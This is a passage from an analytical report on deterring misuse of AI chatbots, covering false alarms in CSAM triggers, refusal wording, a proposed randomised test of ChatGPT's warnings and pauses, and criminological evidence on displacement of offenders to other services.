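| 0.15% | 99% | 99.5% | 23% |
| 0.15% | 90% | 99.5% | 21% |
| 0.15% | 99% | 99.95% | 75% |
| 0.015% | 99% | 99.5% | 3% |

Precision hardly changes with a large loss of sensitivity, but it more than triples when false alarms fall tenfold. The last row is probably the most realistic for CSAM in a general assistant, because most people use ChatGPT for work, study or everyday questions, whereas Pornhub's users were already looking for sexual material. A trigger that does well on a test set where perhaps half the examples are real cases can therefore be wrong most of the times it fires in use.

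OpenAI's new image classifier illustrates the trade-off, though it checks pictures rather than typed requests. Newsroom America reports that, on images users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated the classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about 1.9 times (1/0.52) as likely to be right. One early tester, fal, found that 72 per cent of the classifier's high-confidence flags were new CSAM. At invideo AI, another early tester, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The two figures are not comparable, because a genuine violation may not lead to a ban and because only fal's figure is limited to high-confidence flags.

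A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If a reviewer or another classifier examined the 6,478 flags in the example and judged 95 per cent of each kind correctly, about 1,411 real attempts and 250 false alarms would remain, so 85 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. The second check would also wrongly clear 74 real attempts. This calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. Two classifiers that react to the same alarming words will share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. A person who reads the whole conversation is more likely to notice what both have missed, and OpenAI advises developers to have people review high-confidence or high-severity signals.

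The penalty should also depend on how certain the company is. If three flags in four are wrong, a page that states the law and offers help may still be acceptable, since most innocent users lose only a few seconds reading it. A one-day pause based on the same flags would lock out about 5,000 innocent people per million sessions. Reporting a user to the authorities needs far stronger evidence. ChatGPT uses the same flag for the warning and the pause, so the flag needs to be precise enough to justify the pause.

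Triggers also miss cases. Tech Times UK's *Parents May Not Be Warned When 'ChatGPT for Teens' Flags Serious Risks* (2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, a child safety charity, in which ChatGPT failed to alert parents during hour-long chats about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. That system differs from the trigger for CSAM, and a gradual change over an hour is harder to detect than a single explicit request. But with either system, a company that raises the threshold to avoid flagging innocent users will miss more real cases.

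### People flagged by mistake

The false alarms affect some users more than others, because most people never write anything that resembles a request for CSAM. Those who do so innocently include researchers, content moderators, lawyers and clinicians preparing a case, novelists, parents who have found something on a relative's computer, and survivors describing what happened to them.

Survivors may be a sizeable group. Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) reports a survey of almost 2,000 Australians aged 16 to 18. Of those who had experienced online sexual abuse, 18.7 per cent had told an AI about it and 13.2 per cent had told a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline. Some of these teenagers may tell a chatbot before they tell anyone else, and a mistaken flag would delete what they had written. The specialist support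 that remains available would help them only if it also serves victims, as the options on Google's panel do.

People with innocent reasons for writing about abuse are likely to be flagged repeatedly, because those reasons tend to last. A researcher who studies CSAM policy, or a survivor who returns to the subject every few weeks, can look like a persistent offender. Escalating penalties for repeat attempts therefore concentrate the most severe wrongful penalties on a small number of people. The company could reduce this by having someone read the earlier flagged conversations before it imposes anything longer than the first pause.

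Appeals are the other safeguard. OpenAI allows them when it closes an account over violence, but neither Newsroom America nor Technopolis News mentions an appeal against the 24-hour pause. An appeal that took more than a day to decide would come too late to lift the pause, though it could still help if it cleared the user's record before the next flag. Because the conversation is removed, the user has to explain the disputed messages from memory.

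OpenAI has a clearer remedy when its systems, which estimate users' ages from their behaviour, wrongly place an adult in the teenage version of ChatGPT. The adult can confirm their age through Persona, an identity checking company. A document can prove a person's age but not why they asked a question, so an appeal against a CSAM flag needs a person to read the conversation.

OpenAI's record with other complaints gives some reason to doubt how well it handles appeals from suspended users. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a test in which researchers posing as a 13-year-old in Dublin used the company's European form to report harmful replies from ChatGPT. The test did not cover appeals, which the company may handle better.

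### How a chat differs from a search

The best field evidence on warnings comes from search boxes, and assistants differ from search boxes in ways that could make warnings either more or less effective.

When a search engine removes results, the material still exists on other sites. An assistant would have to create what the user asks for, so a refusal withholds the reward entirely. Adding a warning does nothing more to block that request, so it is useful only if it prevents another request, in the same conversation or a later one.

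Trying again is more likely to work in a chat than on Pornhub or Google, because models refuse inconsistently. Users who learn that persistence sometimes works have a reason to continue, as gamblers do. The pause stops them from trying again while their interest is highest, which no search engine in the studies did.

An account also links attempts that Pornhub and Google could record as separate sessions. OpenAI can see that the same account made a request on Tuesday and another on Friday, so it can count repeat attempts and escalate its response. It recommends that developers who build on its models scramble each user's email address or name into a fixed code, which can link a user's requests without revealing who the user is. This linking fails when someone opens a second account. When a family shares one account, a pause punishes everybody for one person's request.

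The classifier that triggers a warning in a chat may also have pages of context that distinguish a survivor from an offender, if it uses them. A search consists of only a few words, and the married father who called Stop It Now after a Pornhub warning could not have explained what he meant in the search box.

Finally, a chat feels like a conversation with someone. A refusal comes in the same voice that was helpful a moment earlier, and the user can argue with it, which they can't do with a blocked search page. Its tone therefore matters more than that of a notice.

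### How users react to refusals

Wortley argues that heavy-handed controls can provoke people. If this applies to AI assistants, a curt or preachy refusal will cause some of the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Kireyev's logs are partly consistent with this, since users escalated the conflict more often after a refusal than after a normal answer, but the study did not compare different styles of refusal.

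*"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments comparing four ways a model could decline a request: a brief denial with no reason, a reply that gave facts, one that steered the user to something else, and one that expressed an opinion. One experiment covered requests beyond the model's technical abilities, and the other covered requests that a company's policy forbids. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other replies. They generally liked the reply that steered them elsewhere.

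In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Replies that gave general information but no usable detail cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The requester's motive made almost no difference to how people felt about the reply. The researchers also found that current models seldom give such partial answers on their own.

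These results are useful for grey areas of misuse, such as a question about how a scam works, where general information satisfies curious users and gives a fraudster little that a web search would not. They are less useful for CSAM, where no partial answer is acceptable and a company can use only the other elements, a stated reason and a lawful next step. ChatGPT's warning contains both.

Both experiments asked participants to rate replies but did not record whether they would have reworded a refused request later. Someone may dislike a refusal and still give up, or appreciate its courtesy and try again. The participants were also study volunteers, not people pursuing a harmful aim. The nearest evidence on behaviour is the Twitter experiment, which gave some support to a polite tone. A civil refusal with a reason looks like the better default, mainly because it takes no extra effort and is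 kinder to the many innocent people whose requests are flagged. Whether it reduces repeat attempts still needs testing.

### A randomised test

An AI company could measure the effect of its warning by randomly assigning users to different versions. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind on a fake pornography site. Groups of about 100 were enough to detect falls of roughly 20 percentage points or more. A warning in a chat product will probably have a smaller effect, because the refusal already stops most of what the warnings on the fake site stopped, so the test would need more people.

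The main questions for ChatGPT are whether the warning works and whether the pause works. A factorial design, which combines two experiments in one, can answer both. Each account would enter the test at its first flagged request, and a random rule would place it permanently in one of four groups:

| | No pause | 24-hour pause |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral page with a link to help | 1,100 accounts | 1,100 accounts |
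| Warning message with a link to help | 1,100 accounts | 1,100 accounts |

All four groups would get the refusal and the link to help, and the company would go on reporting whatever it must report, so no one would receive harmful material or lose access to support. The neutral page, which would contain only a statement that ChatGPT cannot help with the request, would serve as the control that the honeypot trials lacked. The company would compare the two rows to estimate the effect of the warning and the two columns to estimate the effect of the pause. Each comparison would have 2,200 accounts on each side.

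The main outcome would be whether the account attempted misuse again within 30 days. Counting accounts avoids the main problem with Pornhub's 82 per cent figure, which counted sessions. The 30 days should begin after the first 24 hours for every group, because someone whose access is paused cannot try again and would otherwise count as deterred. The company should report first-day attempts separately, because a pause is partly meant to prevent them.

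The number of accounts follows from the size of the effect the company wants to detect. If a share *p*₁ of accounts try again without the measure and *p*₂ with it, each side of the comparison needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent risk of declaring an effect when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, which means that it would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. Suppose that 30 per cent of accounts would otherwise try again and that the measure cuts this to 26.2 per cent, the same fall of 3.8 points as the Google study estimated for its new panel. Then

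*n* = 7.84 × (0.210 + 0.193) / 0.038² ≈ 2,200

Detecting an effect half as large would take about 9,000 accounts in each group. Testing whether the warning and the pause strengthen each other would take roughly four times as many accounts as testing whether either one works, because it means comparing differences between groups rather than the groups themselves.

False alarms would make a real effect much harder to detect. If only 23 per cent of flags were correct, and innocent users kept setting off the trigger at the same rate whichever version they saw, a true fall of 3.8 percentage points among misusers would appear as a fall of about 0.9 points overall, and the test would need about 43,000 accounts in each group. It would take fewer resources to have reviewers check each first flag without knowing the account's group, and to base the main analysis on confirmed attempts. The false alarms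 would still be worth analysing separately, to see how many innocent users complained, appealed or stopped using the product after each version.

The test would also have to look for attempts that the trigger misses, because the number of flags would fall whether a warned user gave up or learned to phrase the request so that no flag appeared. Reviewers could estimate how often users evade the trigger by reading a random sample of later conversations from every group, though this would mean reading many people's private chats. To catch users who open new accounts, the company could match devices and payment details, as it already does when it enforces bans.

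Someone outside the company should hold the analysis plan and publish the result whatever it is, because the company chooses the trigger and the data and has a stake in the result. OpenAI has already worked with an independent evaluator on a trial of deterrent messages, so this kind of arrangement would not be new to it.

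## Displacement: where deterred users go

A warning in ChatGPT can reduce misuse there without reducing misuse overall, if the people it deters take their requests elsewhere. Criminologists call this displacement, meaning offending that moves to another place, time, method, target, offence or offender because of a preventive measure. None of the studies of warnings followed people to other sites, so most of the evidence on displacement comes from other kinds of prevention, both offline and online.

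### Six forms of displacement

Thomas Reppetto distinguished five forms in 1976, and Robert Barr and Ken Pease added a change of offender in 1990, as Barnes, in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, recounts. Here are the six forms with examples from an AI product:

| What changes | Offline example | Example with an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A burglar waits until the patrols end | A user tries again after a 24-hour pause |
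| Place | A dealer moves to another street | A user opens another company's chatbot |
| Target | A thief picks a car without a steering lock | A user fakes a picture of a classmate when the product blocks celebrities |
| Method | A robber starts using a weapon | A user makes the fake with ordinary photo software |
| Offence | A burglar turns to shoplifting | A user gives up on the fake and sends abusive messages |
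| Offender | A new dealer replaces one the police arrested | Another scammer takes over after a company bans the first |

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* excludes the last form, in which a new offender takes an earlier one's place. It calls this replacement, because the newcomer has not adapted to any obstacle. A company that counts misuse attempts would see much the same result whether they came from displaced users or new ones.

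Displacement is benign when the new offence does less harm than the old one, and malign when it does more. A fraudster who moves from a strong chatbot to one that writes clumsy letters may cheat fewer people. A user who moves from ChatGPT to an open-weight model on a home computer may do more harm than before, because that model may refuse nothing and no company can ban the user, report them or offer them help.

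The opposite of displacement is a diffusion of benefits. It can happen because offenders do not know how far the extra risk extends, or because they overestimate the extra effort. Someone who gets a warning from ChatGPT may assume that every other assistant is monitored too.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson devised a measure in 2003 that compares what a programme gained in one place with what it lost or gained nearby. Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, explain how to use it. The researcher chooses three areas. *A* is the area that got the measure, *B* is the area to which offenders would most likely move, and *C* is a control area that shows the general trend. With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after it,

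quotient = (*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) / (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀)

Suppose that a chatbot company introduces a warning, and that someone could count misuse attempts everywhere:

| | Before | After | Before, as a share of *C* | After, as a share of *C* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A*: the chatbot with the warning | 1,000 | 600 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| *B*: rival chatbots | 400 | 500 | 0.04 | 0.05 | +0.01 |
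| *C*: control | 10,000 | 10,000 | | | |

The quotient is 0.01 / −0.04 = −0.25. Attempts fell by 400 in *A* and rose by 100 in *B*, so displacement offset a quarter of the reduction.

| Quotient | Meaning, if offending fell in *A* |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | The benefit in *B* was greater than in *A* |
| Between 0 and 1 | Some benefit spread to *B* |
| 0 | *B* did not change |
| Between −1 and 0 | Displacement cancelled part of the gain |
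| −1 | Displacement cancelled all of the gain |
| Below −1 | The measure did more harm than good |

The result depends heavily on the control. If *C* had risen from 10,000 to 12,000, *B* would have grown only slightly faster than the general trend, and the quotient would be about −0.03. Almost all of the apparent displacement would then have been part of a wider rise in misuse.

Choosing *B*, the zone where displaced crime might appear, is the hardest step. Ratcliffe and Breen used the weighted displacement quotient to evaluate extra police patrols in Camden, New Jersey, and found that crime fell both in the patrolled areas and in the zones around them. They advise against drawing a simple ring around the target area, because a river or a busy road can stop offenders from crossing. A zone that is too large includes crime unrelated to the measure. This is a serious problem online, where a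 deterred user could go to any of thousands of services. If 100 extra attempts were spread over services that already had 400,000, the increase would be only 0.025 per cent, too small to notice.

The quotient also becomes unstable when *A* barely changes, because its denominator is then close to zero. It counts every offence equally, so it can't be used to distinguish benign displacement from malign.

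### Suicide and domestic gas

The most famous evidence against displacement is the fall in British suicides as gas producers removed carbon monoxide from the domestic supply. The size of the fall depends on the years. According to Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, or by 35 per cent, while they rose in most other European countries. Lester, in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, gives the numbers for 1958 and 1977, between which the fall was 26 per cent:

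| England and Wales | 1958 | 1977 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides by domestic gas | 2,637 | 8 | −2,629 |
| Suicides by all other methods | 2,661 | 3,936 | +1,275 |
| All suicides | 5,298 | 3,944 | −1,354 |

If every additional suicide by another method had been a switch, displacement would have cancelled nearly half of the gain. That is an upper limit, because the population grew and suicides by other methods might have risen anyway. The link with gas itself is strong, since Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content fell. Some people, mostly women and younger men, seem to have switched to drug overdoses, according to *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, a later study of pesticide bans.

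Other countries also made their gas safer, with different results. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries. The first column of numbers below follows from the rates they report:

| Country and period | Gas as a share of suicides at the start | Change in overall suicide rate |
|---|---|---|
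| Scotland, 1962–75 | 46% | −10% |
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | 43% | −33% |
| Netherlands, 1962–73 | 21% | +31% |
| Switzerland, 1954–65 | 16% | −18% |
| West Germany, 1963–76 | 12% | +12% |
| Belgium, 1968–72 to 1978–81 | 4% | +34% |

Where gas accounted for few suicides, removing it could not have lowered the overall rate by much, and other influences decided whether the rate rose or fell. The Dutch case is harder to dismiss, because Lester found that the use of other methods rose there as gas became safer, which he took as evidence of displacement. He and a colleague found no apparent switching in Scotland. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in an article also called *Crime as Opportunity*, examined whether an existing upward trend in suicide had hidden the benefit of safer gas in both countries.

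Lim and colleagues concluded that restricting a poison reduced suicides by that poison without an equivalent shift to other methods. Restriction was most promising when the poison was both common and lethal. By the same reasoning, a safeguard in a chatbot should reduce total harm most when the product accounts for much of the misuse and the alternatives are clearly worse. ChatGPT probably meets the first condition for casual users, but whether it meets the second depends on the type of misuse.

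### What evaluations of crime prevention have found

In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers published a review of 102 evaluations of situational measures. Between them, the evaluations had looked for displacement or diffusion 572 times. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results:

| Form | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
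| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement was therefore far from inevitable. In the 13 studies where the reviewers could compare any crime that moved nearby with the direct effect, the measures still produced a net benefit on average.

Displacement and diffusion are evenly balanced overall only because of the results for place, which accounts for nearly half of the examinations. Across the other four forms, researchers found displacement 28 per cent of the time and diffusion 17 per cent. Changes of method may matter most for AI products, because users can easily reword a request, but researchers examined such changes only 49 times.

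The figures also show only how often researchers saw any displacement, not how large it was in each case. Researchers can miss it when offenders move to another police force's area or to a crime that victims seldom report. Barnes adds that successful projects are more likely to be evaluated and published, and that many studies recorded too few crimes to detect a shift. Barr and Pease argued that no research could rule out total displacement, because offenders might always have shifted in a way nobody checked.

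According to the Center, displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, how well they know the alternatives, and how close those alternatives are. Offenders tend to stay with places and methods they know, so displacement weakens with distance. Someone who occasionally shoplifts from a local supermarket is unlikely to travel across town when the shop improves its security. Physical distance is hardly a barrier online, but a person who has only ever used one chatbot may not know which other services would accept a harmful request.

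### Searches for CSAM after 2013

*Web-based child pornography* (Steel, 2015) contains the earliest measurement of displacement among people looking for CSAM online. It covers the period around 2013, when Google and Microsoft introduced their first warnings and filters but Yandex, a Russian search engine, did nothing comparable. Steel compiled 72 English search terms closely associated with CSAM and tracked how often people used them. Steel also tracked a list of adult pornography terms to check for general trends.

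Searches for CSAM on Google and Bing fell by 67 per cent in a year, and Yandex had no comparable fall. This suggests that the companies' measures worked, because a general loss of interest would have affected Yandex too, but it does not isolate the effect of the warnings. Steel dated the start of the fall to July 2013, according to The Independent. The British prime minister publicly pressed the companies to act that month, but they did not announce the filters and warnings until November, so publicity or unannounced changes may have caused the first part of the fall.

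Steel also warned that Americans could use Yandex with little fear that the Russian authorities would report them. This shows that an alternative existed and people used it, but not that they moved there because of the new controls. Evidence of a move would be a rise in American searches on Yandex after July 2013 comparable to the fall on Google and Bing. The data were poorly suited to this comparison because Google published only relative search volumes. A 67 per cent fall on a very large search engine could easily exceed, in number of searches, any rise on a small one.

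The fixed list of terms is another weakness, because people who switched to other terms would appear to have stopped. Steel had found that many terms from a similar list made in 2009 had already gone out of use, for reasons unrelated to the controls. The study also could not detect a move to the dark web or file-sharing networks.

### Closing the services themselves

Police operations against booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, show in more detail what customers do when a service disappears. In December 2018 the police seized the websites of 15 of the largest booters. Attacks fell for a few weeks and then recovered, according to the same study by Collier and colleagues that measured the effect of the British search adverts.

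Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied a larger operation. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then in business, and in May 2023 the police seized 13 more. The researchers hosted the page that replaced the seized sites, so they could see who kept visiting. They also had four separate measures of attacks:

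| Weekly attacks | Before the first seizures | After |
|---|---|---|
| First network of decoy servers | About 45,000 | About 25,000 |
| Second network of decoy servers | About 80,000 | About 40,000 |
| Alerts from a network security company, for the type of attack booters mainly use | About 100,000 | About 70,000 |
| Booters' own counts | About 55 million | About 45 million |

Attacks recovered within about six weeks. The second wave of seizures had no clear effect. Even the first may have been less effective than it looks, because attacks often dip around Christmas, and two of the four measures also fell significantly in December 2021, when no seizures took place.

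Twenty-five of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours, usually at a very similar address. The revived sites drew 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the originals. All 11 booters in the second wave returned.

Visits fell but attacks recovered, perhaps because the two measures reflect different people. Many casual customers probably gave up or never found the new address. Committed customers, and resellers who buy capacity in bulk, can account for a large share of attacks with few visits. New booters also opened, and two of the biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves. Because the researchers had no control group, they could not calculate a displacement quotient.

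The replacement page recorded visits from about 653,000 internet addresses, and a quarter of them were used to visit more than one of the seized sites. This share understates how many people looked for an alternative, because the researchers could not see visits to booters that were still open. One person may also have several addresses.

Britain's National Crime Agency tried to use displacement to its advantage by setting up fake booters before the seizures. Displaced customers would register on a fake site and then learn that the police ran it. The fake sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months. Vu and colleagues found that forum users later talked more about the risk of arrest and had largely stopped describing booters as legal. This change may be a diffusion of benefits, though few people posted on the subject.

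Dutch police had used a similar method against drug markets on the dark web. In 2017 they secretly took control of a market called Hansa shortly before the authorities closed its larger rival, AlphaBay. The closure displaced large numbers of buyers and sellers to Hansa, where the police recorded what they did.

Bans on online communities have had mixed effects. In 2016 Hack Forums, then the largest hacking forum, closed its section for booters. Customers scattered to separate chat channels on Discord and Telegram, and no central meeting place replaced the section. In 2015 the discussion site Reddit closed two large forums, one devoted to mocking fat people and the other to racism. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) found in *You Can't Stay Here* that many members left Reddit, and that those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 per cent. Hate speech did not noticeably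 increase in the other Reddit forums they joined.

That study covered only Reddit, so it could not show what the departing members did elsewhere. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) followed two other communities from Reddit to their own websites. Both became much less active and attracted fewer newcomers after the move, but members of one posted more hostile content. Displacement was therefore partial, and for one of the groups it was malign.

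### The alternatives to mainstream AI products

A user whom ChatGPT turns away can most easily try another mainstream assistant, but it will probably refuse too. The other options are open-weight models, services built for abuse, and resold access to mainstream models.

The best evidence on who uses open-weight models comes from the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). The foundation's analysts monitor dark web forums and describe open models as "the tool of choice" for people who generate CSAM. One forum they examined in December 2025 offered 202 customised models, some of which reproduced the likeness of real victims. Mai and colleagues found that open-weight models without safeguards gave usable help with fraud far more often than other models did.

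Forum members also warn one another against cloud services such as Grok's image generator, because the company might trace users. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use these services. In January 2026 one offender posted 16 images, three of them illegal in Britain, and claimed to have made them with Grok. The analysts could not verify the claim, and most members appeared unwilling to take the risk.

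Fear of detection keeps even committed offenders off the large commercial products. But many of them seem to have avoided those products from the start, so a new warning in ChatGPT would not reach or displace them. It would reach people who did not know about the risk, did not believe in it, or acted without thinking.

The number of AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse that the foundation identified rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Better video models would have produced a rise in any case, so the increase is not evidence of displacement from safer products. The true number may be higher, because the foundation counts material as AI-generated only when its source or embedded data show that it is.

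Services built for abuse require less skill to use. "Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, and children use them against other children. The foundation cites a British survey in which about one in eight people aged 13 to 17 said they had seen others their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of people. Some chatbot sites are designed for abusive role-play. *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse* (Hardy, 2025) describes 17 confirmed reports of AI-generated CSAM in ten weeks from a single site where users could simulate sexual scenarios with child characters.

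Resold access is the least visible of the alternatives. Someone with an account on a mainstream model sells the use of it to others, who never have to identify themselves to the company. If the company bans the account, the buyer may never see a warning. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that attackers had been using cheap open models and illicitly resold access since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. This does not show that the attackers had first tried the official products and been refused, since they may have chosen these routes because they were cheaper.

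Companies' threat reports cannot show where deterred users go either. A company can describe what an account did before closing it, but it loses sight of the owner afterwards. OpenAI has acknowledged that some banned users open new accounts, but nobody has published a figure for how many go to a competitor.

### Banning nudification apps

Most measures in AI products make one product harder to misuse. A ban on nudify apps instead makes the alternatives (*B* in the displacement quotient) harder to use, so people deterred from the original product (*A*) have fewer places to go.

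The European Union's ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban is an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and also covers AI systems that generate CSAM. In February, the Internet Watch Foundation and six other child protection organisations had called on governments to prohibit such tools everywhere, arguing that they have no good use.

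The case for the ban is strongest for casual users. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate probably relies on an app that is easy to find, cheap and simple. If app stores, search engines and payment companies stop dealing with these apps, many teenagers will not bother to install an open-weight model and learn to use it. The foundation notes that such models typically take more technical skill to set up than a cloud service. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing similarly argues that when a shop known for selling to minors closes, few underage drinkers switch to another, because most shops refuse minors and young people may not know which others will sell to them.

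The case is weaker for determined users. The foundation notes that developers sell these tools across borders, so they will remain available as long as any country allows them. Steel saw the same problem with Yandex. Booters also came back within days of a seizure, but with far fewer visitors. Even if a ban did no more than that, it could still protect many victims.

The ban has applied for only a few days, so there is no evidence of its effect yet. Researchers could compare visits to nudification sites from EU countries with visits from similar countries outside the EU, before and after 2 December. Vu and colleagues used a commercial service that estimates web traffic, and its figures had a correlation of 0.81 with their own server logs. The same kind of estimate would be enough to detect a large fall. However, Europeans who evaded the ban by using a virtual private network would appear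 to be in another country, so their visits would be missing from the EU figures and could be counted among those from outside the EU.

### Whether deterred AI users will switch

Displacement may well be worse for AI products than for street crime, because opening another chatbot in a new tab is easier than learning the streets of a new district, as a burglar who moves must do. A quarter of the visitors to seized booters (sites that sell denial-of-service attacks) tried at least one other booter, even after seeing a police notice on the seized site.

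One argument against displacement is that many people have no lasting wish to offend. Lim and colleagues note that many suicide attempts are impulsive, and that people often give up when their preferred method is not at hand. If that is true of suicide, it should also be true of a request typed out of curiosity. Three quarters of the addresses that reached a seized booter went to no other seized site, and most Pornhub sessions with a warning had only one.

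Neither side has evidence from AI products themselves, apart from the interviewee who went to Gemini when ChatGPT refused to help. Both could also be right, because the people who switch and the people who stop are probably different. A count of attempts can then be misleading. Suppose that a safeguard drives away 400 casual attempts and 100 committed ones, that a tenth of the casual attempts and four fifths of the committed ones reappear elsewhere, and that a committed attempt does 20 times as much harm as a casual one. These figures are invented:

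| | Driven away | Reappear elsewhere | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual attempts | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Committed attempts | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| All attempts | 500 | 120 | 24% |
| Harm, in units of one casual attempt | 2,400 | 1,640 | 68% |

The safeguard keeps three quarters of its benefit when measured by attempts, but loses more than two thirds when measured by harm. Lowering the harm ratio from 20 to 2 would reduce that loss to about a third, so the result depends heavily on whether committed users cause most of the harm. They may well do so in CSAM and serious fraud, while casual users may cause most of the harm from fake nudes of classmates.

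Displacement also depends on what users can get elsewhere. A would-be fraudster who is refused a letter can get one from almost any other model. Someone who wants expert help with a difficult cyberattack may find only a weaker model, and the Internet Watch Foundation cites an estimate that open models lag several months behind the best commercial ones. While that lag lasts, displacement is partly benign, though experts expect the lag to narrow.

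### Following users across companies

No single company can measure displacement, because each sees only its own users. Lantern, a programme the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, could help. It lets member companies share signals, such as usernames and email addresses, about accounts that have broken their rules on child sexual exploitation, so that another company can check whether the same person uses its service. Lantern is meant for enforcement, but matching accounts in this way could also show where people go after a warning.

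Researchers could start by measuring displacement in the randomised test of ChatGPT's warning. An independent body would compare how many accounts a second company flagged within the next 30 days in the warning group and in the neutral-page group. Unlike the displacement quotient, this comparison would not need a separate control area.

Suppose that each group has 8,100 accounts, and that the results are as follows:

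| Within 30 days | Neutral page | Warning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried again on ChatGPT | 2,430 (30%) | 2,122 (26.2%) | −308 |
| Flagged by a partner company | 405 (5%) | 486 (6%) | +81 |

The warning would have stopped 308 people from trying again on ChatGPT and sent 81 to another company, offsetting about 26 per cent of the reduction. By the same formula as before, the test needs about 8,100 accounts in each group to detect a rise from 5 to 6 per cent in the share of users who go to another company. That is nearly four times as many as it needs to detect the effect on ChatGPT, because the change is smaller.

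Barnes notes that researchers have disagreed about whether a new offence counts as displacement only if it happens on the same day as the blocked one, or at any later time. A one-day count would include people who immediately opened another assistant, but a count over several months would also include offences they would have committed anyway. With a randomised control group to estimate those offences, researchers could publish both counts.

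Sharing data in this way could also lead a company to tell its competitors that innocent people had asked for CSAM, because most first flags can be false alarms when misuse is rare. The independent body could reduce this risk by matching scrambled identifiers, returning only totals, and including only cases that a human reviewer had confirmed. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as an attempt, since a company whose system flags users more readily would appear to receive more displaced users.

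The method would still miss much displacement. Lantern concerns child sexual exploitation, so it cannot be used to track fraudsters or hackers. The count would also omit people who used a different email address or moved to an open-weight model, a nudify app or a service outside the programme. If the count showed no displacement among member companies, people might have stopped, or they might have moved to tools with the fewest safeguards. Anonymous surveys on dark web search engines, like those Protect Children runs, could provide some of the missing information by asking people which services they had used before and whether a warning had made them leave.
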